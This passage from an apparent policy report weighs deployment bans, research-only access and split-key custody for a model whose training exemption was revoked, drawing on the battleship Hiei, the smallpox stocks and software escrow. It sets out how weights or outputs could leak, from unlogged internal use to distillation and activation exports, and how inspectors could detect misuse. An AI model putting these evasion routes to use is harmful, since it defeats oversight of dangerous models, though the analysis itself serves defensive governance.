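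Under a complete ban on internal use, loading the weights would itself be a breach, whatever the reason, so inspectors would not have to read requests and guess at motives. The ban would also stop safety testing and bug fixes. An authority that needs those could allow them on one isolated machine with full logging, and forbid use of the model everywhere else.

The order should also cover outputs the developer has already saved, because the developer could still train a successor on them after switching off the model. It should require the developer to list these collections and stop training on them, and it should distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental contact, as the rules for other developers do.

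The EU regulation gives inspectors much of the access they would need. During an evaluation, the Commission may demand the weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access that employees have. To keep the evaluation confidential, it may also require the provider to switch off logging of the inspectors' activity. Under a deployment ban, the developer's records would then omit the inspectors' use of the model. The inspectors would need to keep their own log so that the developer could not blame them for its own unlogged use.

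### The battleship Hiei

Naval disarmament between the world wars is a test case for letting an owner keep a dangerous asset under a promise not to use it. The powers scrapped many of their surplus battleships but converted a few to other uses.

The Washington treaty of 1922, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set strict terms for scrapping warships. For the first group of ships, the owner had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make each one incapable of fighting. This meant removing or destroying the guns, ammunition, torpedo equipment and fire-control instruments, along with either the main engines or the side armour and conning tower. Within 18 months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. The treaty forbade turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, with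 a limited exception for aircraft carriers.

Japan's battleship Hiei was on the list of ships it could keep in 1922. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains that the London treaty of 1930 then required Japan to reduce its ten such ships to nine, and Hiei became a training ship. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, required Japan to remove the conning tower, most of the side armour, any torpedo tubes, and the boilers that allowed more than 18 knots. The ship could keep three gun turrets and enough ammunition for target practice. The navy removed the fourth turret and all but nine of the boilers, which cut the speed from 27.5 knots to 18.

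An owner that kept a converted ship as a target or for experiments promised not to recondition it for war, while an owner that kept one for training promised only not to use it for any combatant purpose. A deployment ban can have the same gap if it forbids use but lets the developer improve the model or keep a cluster of servers ready for it.

The London treaty's limits on battleships expired at the end of 1936. Japan gave Hiei new boilers and engines, restored the fourth turret and the armour, and declared the work complete on January 31, 1940. The ship could now reach 30.5 knots, faster than when it was new. In December 1941 it helped escort the aircraft carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

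Hiei is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often owners go back on such arrangements. The treaty also allowed one American and one British battleship to become training ships, and neither returned to the battle fleet. Japan rebuilt Hiei after the restrictions had ended, so the case is also weak evidence about cheating. It does show that a converted asset remains available if the agreement collapses or the owner leaves it, whereas a scrapped ship could not be brought back after a change of policy.

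### Breakout time for ships and weights

Breakout time makes the comparison more exact. The figures for models below combine the examples from earlier sections with the draft treaty's chip speeds.

| Starting point | What the owner must do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapped battleship | Build a new one | 2 years 9 months, as for Hiei in 1911–1914 |
| Hiei as a training ship | Restore guns, armour and engines | 3 years, including major improvements |
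| Deleted model, with code and data kept | Repeat a run of 5×10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s | 58 days |
| Checkpoint from four-fifths of the way through that run | Finish the run on the same chips | 12 days |
| Finished model under a deployment ban | Copy 2 TB to a server and start it | Under an hour |

Rebuilding Hiei took about as long as building it, but Japan did much more than reverse the conversion. Putting back only the old guns and armour would presumably have been quicker. Even so, it was heavy work in a dockyard, where other navies had some chance of noticing it.

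A deployment ban leaves the model intact, so the developer could restart it without rebuilding anything. The return of Fable 5 shows how quickly even a large service can restart. Customers had access the day after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had permission and time to prepare, but a developer breaking a ban to use the model internally would need only one server and would not have to restore a public service.

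The authority can delay large-scale use by removing the chips that served the model or assigning them to other work. This would do little to prevent use on a cluster too small for the draft treaty to monitor. Deleting the optimiser state would make it harder to resume training smoothly, but the model would still run. Sealing the drives would help inspectors discover a breach afterwards, but it wouldn't delay the breach much. Giving the only decryption key to someone else would cause a real delay, but that is custody rather than a deployment ban.

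The number of chips also matters when a model is deleted. With 10,000 H100s instead of 1,000, the 58 days in the table fall to about six, so deletion delays the developer much less if it keeps its training data, code and a large cluster.

Breakout time is useful only if it is longer than an authority needs to notice a breach and respond. Three years of work in a dockyard can leave time for protests, negotiations or a rival building programme. If breakout takes less than an hour, inspectors would usually find out after the model had already run, so a deployment ban has to rely mainly on the threat of punishment. That threat is credible against a company with customers and other products to lose. Anthropic, for example, obeyed an order it thought was wrong. The threat is weaker against a developer that has already broken the terms of its exemption, and it may not deter a thief at all.

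## Allowing research access only

Research-only access works like a deployment ban with an exception for approved studies. Researchers might investigate how a dangerous ability arose, whether a safeguard would have contained it, or how to recognise the model's derivatives. These studies require running the model, so the authority must control both what researchers do with it and what they take away.

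### Levels of access

Most published work on access levels concerns outside testing of new models before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, depending on how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see. For a model whose exemption has been revoked, it helps to treat fine-tuning and possession of the weights separately, because fine-tuning creates new models and possession puts the weights beyond the authority's control.

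Researchers with query-only access send the model questions and read its answers. They can test for known dangers, such as whether the model can help with a cyberattack, and look for jailbreaks. These tests work best on a version that has no refusal training and has its filters turned off, because a refusal can otherwise look like inability. That version would also help a malicious researcher carry out an attack. Nobody can try every input, and Charnock and colleagues note that query-only methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The answers can also leak, and someone with enough of them could distil the model.

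The next level adds activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Researchers can use them to look for internal signs of deception or for abilities that don't show up in the answers. Researchers may also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which makes capability estimates more precise. Those probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design. Gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the result, reveal more. Charnock and colleagues write that, in the worst case, someone could use this deeper access to reconstruct some of the weights.

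Activations also take up a lot of space. If a model has 60 layers and each outputs 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, saving them all produces about a megabyte per token. The activations for half a million tokens would take up about as much space as the weights of a trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A researcher allowed to take out that much data without inspection could take out the weights instead.

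Fine-tuning inside a closed facility lets researchers check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard. Each experiment produces a derivative model, which has to go on the inventory. The fine-tuning data and method could also leak, and they might work on other models.

Researchers who have their own copy of the weights can do every kind of study, but most kinds don't require one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights in white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers can do white-box work on site or through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A researcher with a private copy could start misusing it in under an hour, just as a developer under a deployment ban could, so an authority would need an unusually good reason to allow private copies.

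*Frontier AI Auditing* lists training data, source code and logs as a separate kind of access. Research access to them needs a separate decision, just as they needed a separate list in the inventory.

### Current practice and secure facilities

Outside testers usually get much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* says their access is often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Testing time can also be short. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

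Tests are short partly because of release deadlines. A model whose exemption has been revoked has no release date, so researchers could test it for longer. Its weights are frozen, so a second team can repeat a study on the same model months later. The authority would need a legal right to research access, since a developer that has just lost its exemption may not grant it voluntarily.

The safeguards for a closed facility already exist in other industries. Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening, escorts, on-site reading rooms, a ban on wireless connections for outside devices, logs of every file opened, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely.

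Technical alternatives are less mature. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. For now, a guarded room with a few isolated servers is probably more dependable.

### What counts as research

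An order that permits "research" without defining it could permit the work the moratorium is meant to stop. Research includes developers' search for better training methods, and a strong model can help with that. Barnett and colleagues rate structured access as technically ready, but they judge that defining and prohibiting dangerous algorithmic research still needs significant effort. An authority could therefore have a facility for structured access ready before it has a usable rule about what people may do there.

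One approach is to permit a short list of questions:

- Does the model have a particular dangerous ability?
- What inside the model produces that ability, or some other unsafe behaviour?
- Does a proposed safeguard or monitoring method work on it?
- How can inspectors recognise its derivatives?

The order would then exclude some activities whatever their stated aim: comparing training methods to find which gives the strongest model, making the model cheaper to run, using it to help develop other AI systems, and training other models on its outputs. The narrow exception for distilling test students would still apply.

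A study that tests how dangerous a model could become may also show how to build a more capable system. Testers try to get the model's best performance, often by building software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Charnock and colleagues note that such software can significantly change performance even if the model stays the same. The authority could allow the test but keep the software inside the facility and release only the score.

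### The smallpox stocks

The smallpox virus, variola, provides more than forty years of evidence on keeping something dangerous for research alone. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* recounts that the Assembly also called for all stocks to be destroyed except those at two centres, one American and one Soviet. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975 and only two did by 1984. The two official stocks are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia.

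WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the rules. Researchers may use live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories at those two sites, and only with WHO's permission. An advisory committee assesses each project, and WHO's secretariat approves it. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from its DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20 percent of the genome. The limits have been contested. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that WHO's advisers had earlier proposed letting the two teams insert a fluorescent marker gene to help test drugs.

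Retention was supposed to be temporary. A WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining smallpox stocks in 1994, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly agreed and set a date of June 30, 1999. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* says research until then was to cover only diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine. In 1999 the Assembly instead let the stocks be kept, provided the research had definite goals and a time limit. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" because the research would not be finished that year. In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to put off setting a date for five years, and Iran led the opposition. The Assembly settled on three years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks*. Later discussions also failed to set a date.

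Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks argue that the virus could leak or reach people who would misuse it, and that scientists can make vaccines and study the genome without live virus. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, notes that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds that if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. It also argues that keeping them gives hostile states an excuse to develop biological weapons.

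Those who favour retention say the work is unfinished. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought live smallpox virus was still needed to develop antivirals, because they wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which US regulators had approved that July. Most saw no need for it to develop further vaccines, and they were divided over diagnostic tests. The programme has produced useful results, and some countries later used smallpox drugs and vaccines against mpox, a related disease.

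The advisers' reasons have also changed over time. By 2023 they were citing falling immunity, the mpox outbreak and advances in synthetic biology, according to WHO's Chinese-language report *根除天花* (2024). They concluded that live virus was still essential and that developing more antivirals would not be quick. These may be good reasons, but a programme that can keep adding reasons has no set end point. After the 2011 review, the People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of approved projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero. WHO's advisers assessed ten ongoing projects in 2018, and 12 new and ongoing ones in 2023.

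In June 2014, workers at a US government facility in Maryland found 16 old vials that were labeled as smallpox or might have contained it, and six held live virus. Scientists at the official repository sequenced the samples, which were then destroyed in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. The official count of two sites holding the virus had been wrong for about thirty years. A forgotten vial could cause an accidental outbreak, so the find weakens the claim that any new case would have to be deliberate. It also supports the argument for keeping some ability to respond.

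Synthetic biology complicated the debate further, because destroying the smallpox stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for good. In 2016, WHO's advisers heard that scientists at the University of Alberta, with modest funding from the company Tonix, had used a published genetic sequence to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct. The stated purpose was a new smallpox vaccine, but *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific basis weak and the business case even weaker. Anyone approving studies on a model whose training exemption has been revoked would need to test their stated purpose in the same way.

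WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that the advisers reached a consensus to keep the virus, that the Assembly endorsed this in 2024, and that another review is planned for 2029 or sooner.

WHO is supposed to inspect both sites every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic probably explains much of that gap. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned that the country had lost its say in overseeing the stocks. WHO (2026) reports that inspectors still visited Atlanta that spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction. Inspections there now depend on the goodwill of a government that has left the organisation.

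### The chemical weapons allowance

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a research exception, but it limits the quantity. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous agents, such as nerve agents, and some of their ingredients. States may have them only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or for work on defences against chemical weapons. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, and WTO's *International export regulations and controls* gives the same ceiling for transfers.

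The convention also requires most production of these chemicals to take place at a single small-scale facility approved by the state. The treaty text from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres and bans continuous production lines. Under the exceptions in the US government's copy, one other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it. Inspectors may visit any declared production facility, according to guidance from the UK government (2016).

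Chemicals can be added to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW (2020), which oversees the convention, explained that the existing declaration rules also apply to these additions. A list of forbidden AI studies would need a similar way to add methods that nobody had thought of when the exemption began.

The one-tonne ceiling has no direct counterpart for weights. A chemical weapon uses up its chemical, so a laboratory with 100 grams can do research but can't supply an army. One copy of a model can be loaded onto any number of chips, and its holder can make a thousand more copies. Limiting a laboratory to one copy makes the weights easier to guard, but does little to limit the harm if they leak. Viruses multiply too, and WHO's smallpox rules limit which places and projects can use the virus rather than how much of it they can hold. The closest equivalent to the 20 percent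 rule might be to give a researcher only a few of a model's layers, which would be enough for some studies but not for running the model.

### Limits on computation, outputs and users

Limiting computation is the closest substitute for the tonne limit, because it caps how much work a model can do in a given time. A server with eight H100s, running a 4-bit trillion-parameter model at a tenth of the draft treaty's chip speed, would generate about 35 million tokens a day if the model used every weight for each token. At that rate, a test with 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 14 hours, while a million such answers, enough for a large distillation set, would take about two months. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token and would run much faster, so the authority should measure the real speed before setting the limit.

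A small server also limits fine-tuning. Adjusting every weight in the usual way would need 12 to 14 TB of memory, or at least 150 H100s. Eight chips could still train a small add-on to the compressed weights, and this may be enough to remove a safeguard.

Outputs need their own limit, because a bandwidth cap that slows weight theft does little to stop distillation. At about four bytes per token, a million answers take up only 8 GB. At one megabyte per second, copying them out would take a little over two hours, compared with about six days for the compressed weights. The authority would do better to limit outputs by token count and have someone review every export.

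Limiting the number of users leaves fewer people to screen and watch. This is a weak safeguard on its own, because one dishonest researcher with unlimited computation could still produce a whole training set.

### Decisions for the authority

The authority has to decide who may apply. Government institutes and independent researchers are obvious candidates. The developer's staff know the model best, but if the developer broke the terms of its exemption, the authority could let them answer questions but not operate the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may carry knowledge from one to another. The authority could require applicants to disclose such work and stay out of capability research for a set period afterwards.

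Applicants should also have to show that they need this particular model and couldn't answer their research question equally well with an openly available one. Similarly, WHO regularly asks its advisers whether researchers still need live smallpox virus, and the advisers have concluded that for some purposes they no longer do.

Approval works better if specialists judge whether a study is sound and the authority decides whether to allow it. In the smallpox programme, the same committee assesses projects and advises on whether research should continue. Its members are well informed, but they may value the work more than outsiders do. A separate body could decide whether the whole programme should continue.

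By default, nothing should leave the facility without review. Scores and short summaries are usually safe to release. Full transcripts are riskier because they may contain details about pathogens or ways to bypass safeguards. Fine-tuned versions of the model and raw activations should stay inside. Reviewers can't read millions of tokens, so the export rules should limit the length of each export as well as its content.

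Each study needs an end date on which the researchers' accounts close automatically, and so does the programme as a whole. After the World Health Assembly dropped the 1999 date for destroying the smallpox stocks, it never agreed on a new one, so the stocks were kept by default. Research access to a model could instead end on a fixed date unless the authority renewed it. This would stop a temporary programme from becoming permanent through inaction, though the authority would still have to decide what to do with the weights.

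### Signs of misuse

The easiest sign of misuse to check for is a study without a clear safety question. A team approved to test for cyberattack skills has little reason to ask the model for thousands of general mathematics solutions or for help with training code. Inspectors should compare the team's requests with the approved plan, because a team can use a sensible application to hide a different project.

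Unusually high output is another warning sign. If a plan calls for 20 million tokens and the server produces 200 million, the team should have to explain the difference before it continues. A large batch of varied, polished answers looks more like training data than test output, especially if nobody scores them. The facility's staff should keep the logs so that researchers can't edit them.

Misuse may also come to light when a derivative appears on a public site or behind another company's service. The fingerprinting tests can often link a fine-tuned copy to the original, but distillation is harder to prove. By the time a derivative appears, others may have copied it, so this evidence is more useful for punishing a leak than for preventing one. Knowledge is even harder to trace, because a researcher who remembers a useful training method can take it to another employer without copying any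 files.

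## Placing the weights in the custody of a third party

Custody stops the developer from running the model but preserves it, so the authority can still allow research or a return to service later. If the weights are encrypted, the custodian needs to control only the key, because the file is useless without it. The key is normally 32 bytes long, however large the file is.

### The procedure

A mistake in an early step may go unnoticed until somebody tries to open the file years later, so the custodians should test each step before the developer gives up its own copies.

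1. Inspectors check the file. They compare its hash with the inventory, load the model on an isolated machine, ask it a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with the frozen model's.
2. A device under the custodians' control generates a random key and encrypts the file. The developer must never see the key, because it could keep a copy.
3. Inspectors decrypt a test copy and check that its hash matches the original. They also record the hash of the encrypted file, so that anyone can later confirm it is intact without opening it.
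4. The device splits the key into shares, one for each custodian. The custodians rebuild the key from the shares once, as a test, and the device then erases the whole key.
5. The custodians store the encrypted file and the shares in separate places, with at least two copies of the file.
6. The developer removes every plain (unencrypted) copy on the inventory while inspectors watch. Proving that no others exist is a separate problem.
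7. From then on, the custodians log every access, and someone from outside the requesting organisation witnesses it.

The questions in step 1 guard against a fake deposit. *Proof of retention*, a blog post about proving that AI companies still hold their retired models, notes that a company could register a file of zeros and keep it, and the hash would match every time. So inspectors need to see the registered file working as the model.

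When the authority approves a later use, the custodians should rebuild the key inside a sealed device that sends the weights to an isolated server. If anyone sees the key, changing it helps only partly, because the old key still opens any old copy of the encrypted file.

### Splitting the key

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. The key is one point on a random curve, and each custodian receives a different point on it. If the custodians pool enough points, they can work out the curve and read off the key.

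*Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), which uses the method to divide goods fairly and privately, gives the general rule. If opening the file should take *t* shares, the device picks a random polynomial of degree at most *t* − 1 whose constant term is the secret. It does all the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

Suppose the secret is 5, the prime is 17 and any three custodians should be able to open the file. The device picks two random coefficients, say 3 and 2, which gives

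f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (mod 17).

The first custodian receives f(1) = 10. The second receives 2, the remainder from f(2) = 19, and the third receives 15, the remainder from f(3) = 32. A fourth and fifth custodian would receive 15 and 2. Each custodian also needs to know the value of x for their share.

To recover the secret, the custodians calculate f(0). For the shares at 1, 2 and 3, the standard formula for drawing a curve through three points reduces to

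f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 6 + 15 = 39,

and 39 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Any other three of the five shares give the same answer with different multipliers.

Suppose the first two custodians conspire. They know 10 and 2 but not the third share, *y*, so the formula gives them 24 + *y*, or 7 + *y* modulo 17. As *y* runs from 0 to 16, the result takes every value from 0 to 16 exactly once, so all 17 secrets are still equally likely. A real key has 2^256 possible values instead of 17, and more computing power doesn't help the conspirators, because their two shares contain no information about the key.

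The key is vulnerable when it is split and when it is rebuilt, because the device doing either briefly holds the whole key. A custodian could also hand in a false share, which would make the others rebuild the wrong key. Recording a hash of each share at the start would reveal the false one.

Splitting the weights themselves among the custodians is less secure than encrypting the whole file, which leaves nothing to retrain from. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that the amount of training needed to restore a model with missing parameters depended mainly on which parts were missing rather than how many parameters they contained. A custodian with most of the layers and enough chips might therefore rebuild the rest. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a related approach, which makes a model unusable by altering a small set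 of sensitive weights and treats their original values as the key. Most of the weights stay readable, so retraining could be a risk there too.

### How many shares to require

Requiring more shares makes a wrongful release harder but also makes it easier for one custodian to block a proper release. The table shows this trade-off under invented assumptions. Over the period of custody, each custodian has a 10 percent chance of wrongly giving up its share, through theft, bribery or collusion, and a 10 percent chance of losing the share or permanently refusing to use it. The custodians' failures are independent.

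| Shares needed | Holders who can block release | Chance of wrongful release | Chance that release becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Splitting the key among five holders and requiring any three to unlock the weights reduces the risk of both wrongful release and a lost key, compared with a single holder. This suits a medical model whose exemption has merely expired. For a model that proved dangerous, a wrongful release would be much worse than losing the key, so requiring four of the five is more suitable. Requiring all five comes close to a slow, unplanned deletion, because the loss of any one share would make the weights unrecoverable.

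The total number of shares matters as well as the number needed to approve a use. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes a hypothetical model that any two people out of millions could approve for a given use. Two of them would nearly always agree, so the model would feel almost open to all.

Custodians can have unequal power. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) describes the traditional solution of giving a more important party several shares. Suppose the United States and China hold three shares each, three neutral bodies hold one each, and seven shares are needed to open the file. The two states have only six between them, and so does either state with all three neutral bodies. Release therefore requires both states and at least one neutral body. The drawback is that either state can block release for ever.

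### Choosing the custodians

The table's percentages apply only if the holders fail independently. Five agencies of one government, for example, are closer to one holder than to five, because the same minister or court can give orders to all of them.

A national regulator can act quickly, has legal power over the developer, and can vet its staff more thoroughly than a company can. But if it holds the whole key, its government controls the model and could use it in secret. A regulator is a reasonable sole custodian for an expired medical model, but a poor one for a model that could help with weapons or surveillance.

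An international body is harder for one government to control, but its voting rules may decide the outcome in advance. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can act on its own initiative only by consensus, and any member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. If the same rules applied to weights in custody, the United States or China could block any release. The draft also forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility, although the Technical Body may request checkpoints. Leaving the encrypted weights where they are and giving the custodians only the key would fit the draft most easily.

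Commercial escrow firms already have the contracts, vaults and testing staff, but they are subject to local courts and can go bankrupt or change owners. Iron Mountain, a large records-storage company, sold its escrow business to a competitor, NCC Group, for example. A firm can hold the encrypted file or one of several shares of the key, but an authority would take a large risk by giving it everything needed to open a dangerous model.

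Rival states that must act together are the least likely to collude but also the most likely to deadlock. Deadlock is tolerable if keeping the model locked is the safe outcome, but much less so if hospitals are waiting for the model or the authority urgently needs it to test a defence. A war or a withdrawal from the treaty could make a temporary refusal permanent.

### Lessons from software escrow

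Software companies have used escrow for decades to protect customers who depend on a program in case its developer goes out of business. The developer deposits the source code, the human-readable version that programmers need to repair the program, with a neutral agent, who releases it if that happens. Raymond adds in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (2007) that customers also use escrow as leverage over a developer whose support disappoints them.

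Software escrow has almost the opposite purpose to custody after a revocation. The customer wants the code released, and the developer keeps using its own copy. Escrow therefore offers no experience of removing the depositor's other copies, but it shows how deposits and release conditions go wrong.

Deposits are often unusable. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* states that more than 76 percent of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete. Of the examined deposits, 92 percent would compile only after developers supplied more information, and 38 percent of the verified ones had no configuration or build instructions. The figures are undated and come from a company that was selling the tests, so they may not represent deposits in general. A developer that resents the order has less reason to hand over a working deposit than one trying to please a customer.

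Iron Mountain offered four levels of testing: listing the contents, compiling the program, comparing the result with the customer's version, and running it in full. A model needs similar tests. Besides the weights, the deposit should contain the file that describes the model's architecture, the tokeniser that turns text into numbers, and the software that loads and runs the model. Someone other than the developer's staff should get the model running from the deposit alone. The National Law Review also advises customers to make developers keep their deposits up to date. The weights are frozen, but the software and chips used to run them change, so the custodians should repeat the running test every few years.

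Release conditions can also cause disputes. In 2010 a Singapore company, Tridex, demanded the source code of an electronic plate system because the developer's American parent had entered bankruptcy reorganisation. The developer, Astrata, told the escrow agent not to release it, arguing that a genuine reconstruction did not count. Given conflicting instructions, the agent asked the courts to decide, and a court took control of the deposit.

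More than a year after the demand, the case was before Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal. In *Astrata (Singapore) Pte Ltd v Portcullis Escrow Pte Ltd* (2011), the judges complained that the contracts didn't make clear whether such disputes should go to arbitration. They also noted that the drafter seemed to have copied standard clauses written for English insolvency law into an agreement involving an American company.

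In the English case FilmFlex v Piksel, the main contract for a film-streaming platform allowed the escrowed material to be released if the customer appointed another supplier. The escrow agreement, based on the agent's standard form, had no such condition. In 2015 Mrs Justice Rose held that the developer still had to arrange the release, because the parties had chosen the terms of the main contract for themselves. A training exemption and its custody agreement should share one list of release conditions, name the body that settles disputes, and keep the weights locked until that body decides.

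The developer's bankruptcy could also put the weights at risk. Raymond quotes American lawyers who warned in the 1980s that a clause releasing code on bankruptcy could be invalid, and that an escrow agent might have to return the deposit to the bankrupt company's estate. Congress gave licensees some protection in 1988, but an authority holding a model whose exemption was revoked is not a licensee. The weights might be the developer's most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them. The authority's right to hold the key should therefore be based on a statute or on the exemption itself, with an express rule for bankruptcy.

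### Seals, cameras and protection against theft

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can't keep an inspector beside every container, so its inspectors close containers with seals that show signs of tampering if opened. Some electronic seals also record the time of each opening. Between visits, cameras in tamper-evident housings photograph the storage area. Scher and Thiergart propose similar cameras in data centres to confirm that declared chips stay there.

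Seals and cameras reveal access but don't prevent it, which is a more serious limit for weights than for uranium. A nuclear inspector who finds a broken seal can measure the material again to see whether any is missing. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds a broken seal on a drive of unencrypted weights has to assume that somebody copied them. If the weights are encrypted, a copy is harmless as long as the key is safe. The best seals and cameras should therefore go on the places that hold the shares of the key. If a seal there is broken, the custodians should make new shares and destroy the old ones.

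Standards for protecting weights against theft are still developing. The research institute RAND defined five security levels. *Securing AI from exfiltration* summarises them as running from SL1, which protects against low-skilled attackers, to SL5, which protects against expert state attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so an authority can't buy it today.

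Several of the draft's rules suit a custodian:

- Two authorised people must approve any operation on the weights, and technical controls such as split keys should enforce this.
- Nobody may be alone in the secure area.
- The weights stay in an isolated part of the network within a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Keys stay in protected hardware that the main computer can't read.

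A custodian has an easier job than an AI company because it only has to store the weights. It can keep the drives disconnected from any network, and it needs AI chips only when someone has permission to use the model. Vetting staff is harder. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state and leave open whether companies will need government help. They also question how much assurance a facility provides if its own security chief certifies it. An authority using a commercial custodian should do the certifying itself.

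### Theft from the custodian and misuse by a state

Moving a dangerous model into a vault could make it easier to steal, since everyone knows where it is. *Proof of retention* favors leaving the file with the developer, who regularly publishes a short mathematical proof of still having it. The post describes this as safer than escrow because it creates no new copy. The proof serves its purpose of showing that a company hasn't deleted a retired model. After a revocation, however, the authority needs to know that the developer isn't using the model, which the proof doesn't show.

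Giving the custodians only the key meets most of this objection. The encrypted file can stay on the developer's own drives, and each custodian holds only a short share of the key, so no one makes another copy of the model. A thief would need the file and, under a three-of-five rule, shares from three organisations. Storage is cheap whether the custodians hold the file or only the key. *Proof of retention* estimates the cost at about $10,000 over thirty years for a multi-terabyte model, although guards and inspections would cost far more.

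A harder objection to answer is that a government might revoke an exemption because a model is too dangerous for a company, then use the model itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse features of their treaty, and they suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Split keys can enforce multilateral control, because a state with too few shares can't open the file whatever its laws allow. The protection fails if the state can compel other holders to hand over the shares it needs, so no country should have jurisdiction over enough shares to open the file. It also fails if the state obtained a copy of the weights before the custodians encrypted them.

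Some people may need to use the model but shouldn't receive its weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* describes a proof of concept, built with the company Mithril Security, that lets a borrower run a custodian's model on the borrower's own machines without direct access to the weights. A custodian could use such a system to keep a medical model available to hospitals, but would be relying on the chip's security, which a well-resourced state might be able to break.

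### Encrypting from the first checkpoint

The most serious objection is that custody controls only the copies that reach the custodians, so it fails if the developer keeps a single unencrypted copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and adds that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

An authority can reduce this risk by setting up custody before training begins, when there are no weights to hide. The custodians create a public key, which can only encrypt, and a private key, which can decrypt, and they split the private key among themselves. The training cluster encrypts every checkpoint with the public key before writing it to storage, so readable weights never reach an ordinary drive. If the authority revokes the exemption, the custodians refuse to decrypt anything further and inspectors switch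 off the cluster, which clears its memory. The developer still has all its files but can't read them, which raises the breakout time in the earlier example of an interrupted run from 12 days to 58.

Encrypting a 14 TB checkpoint would take only about a minute on the servers used for a 1,000-chip run. Such a run uses about 125 servers, and each would encrypt roughly 112 GB at 2 GB per second.

Restarts cause much more delay. Large runs fail regularly, and the cluster then can't read its latest checkpoint without the custodians. If the 58-day run failed every two days and gathering three custodians took six hours each time, the chips would stand idle for about a week in total. The custodians could instead use networked machines that approve restarts automatically while the exemption is valid. That would cut the delay to minutes, but attackers could reach the shares over the network, and a fault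 at the custodians could halt the run.

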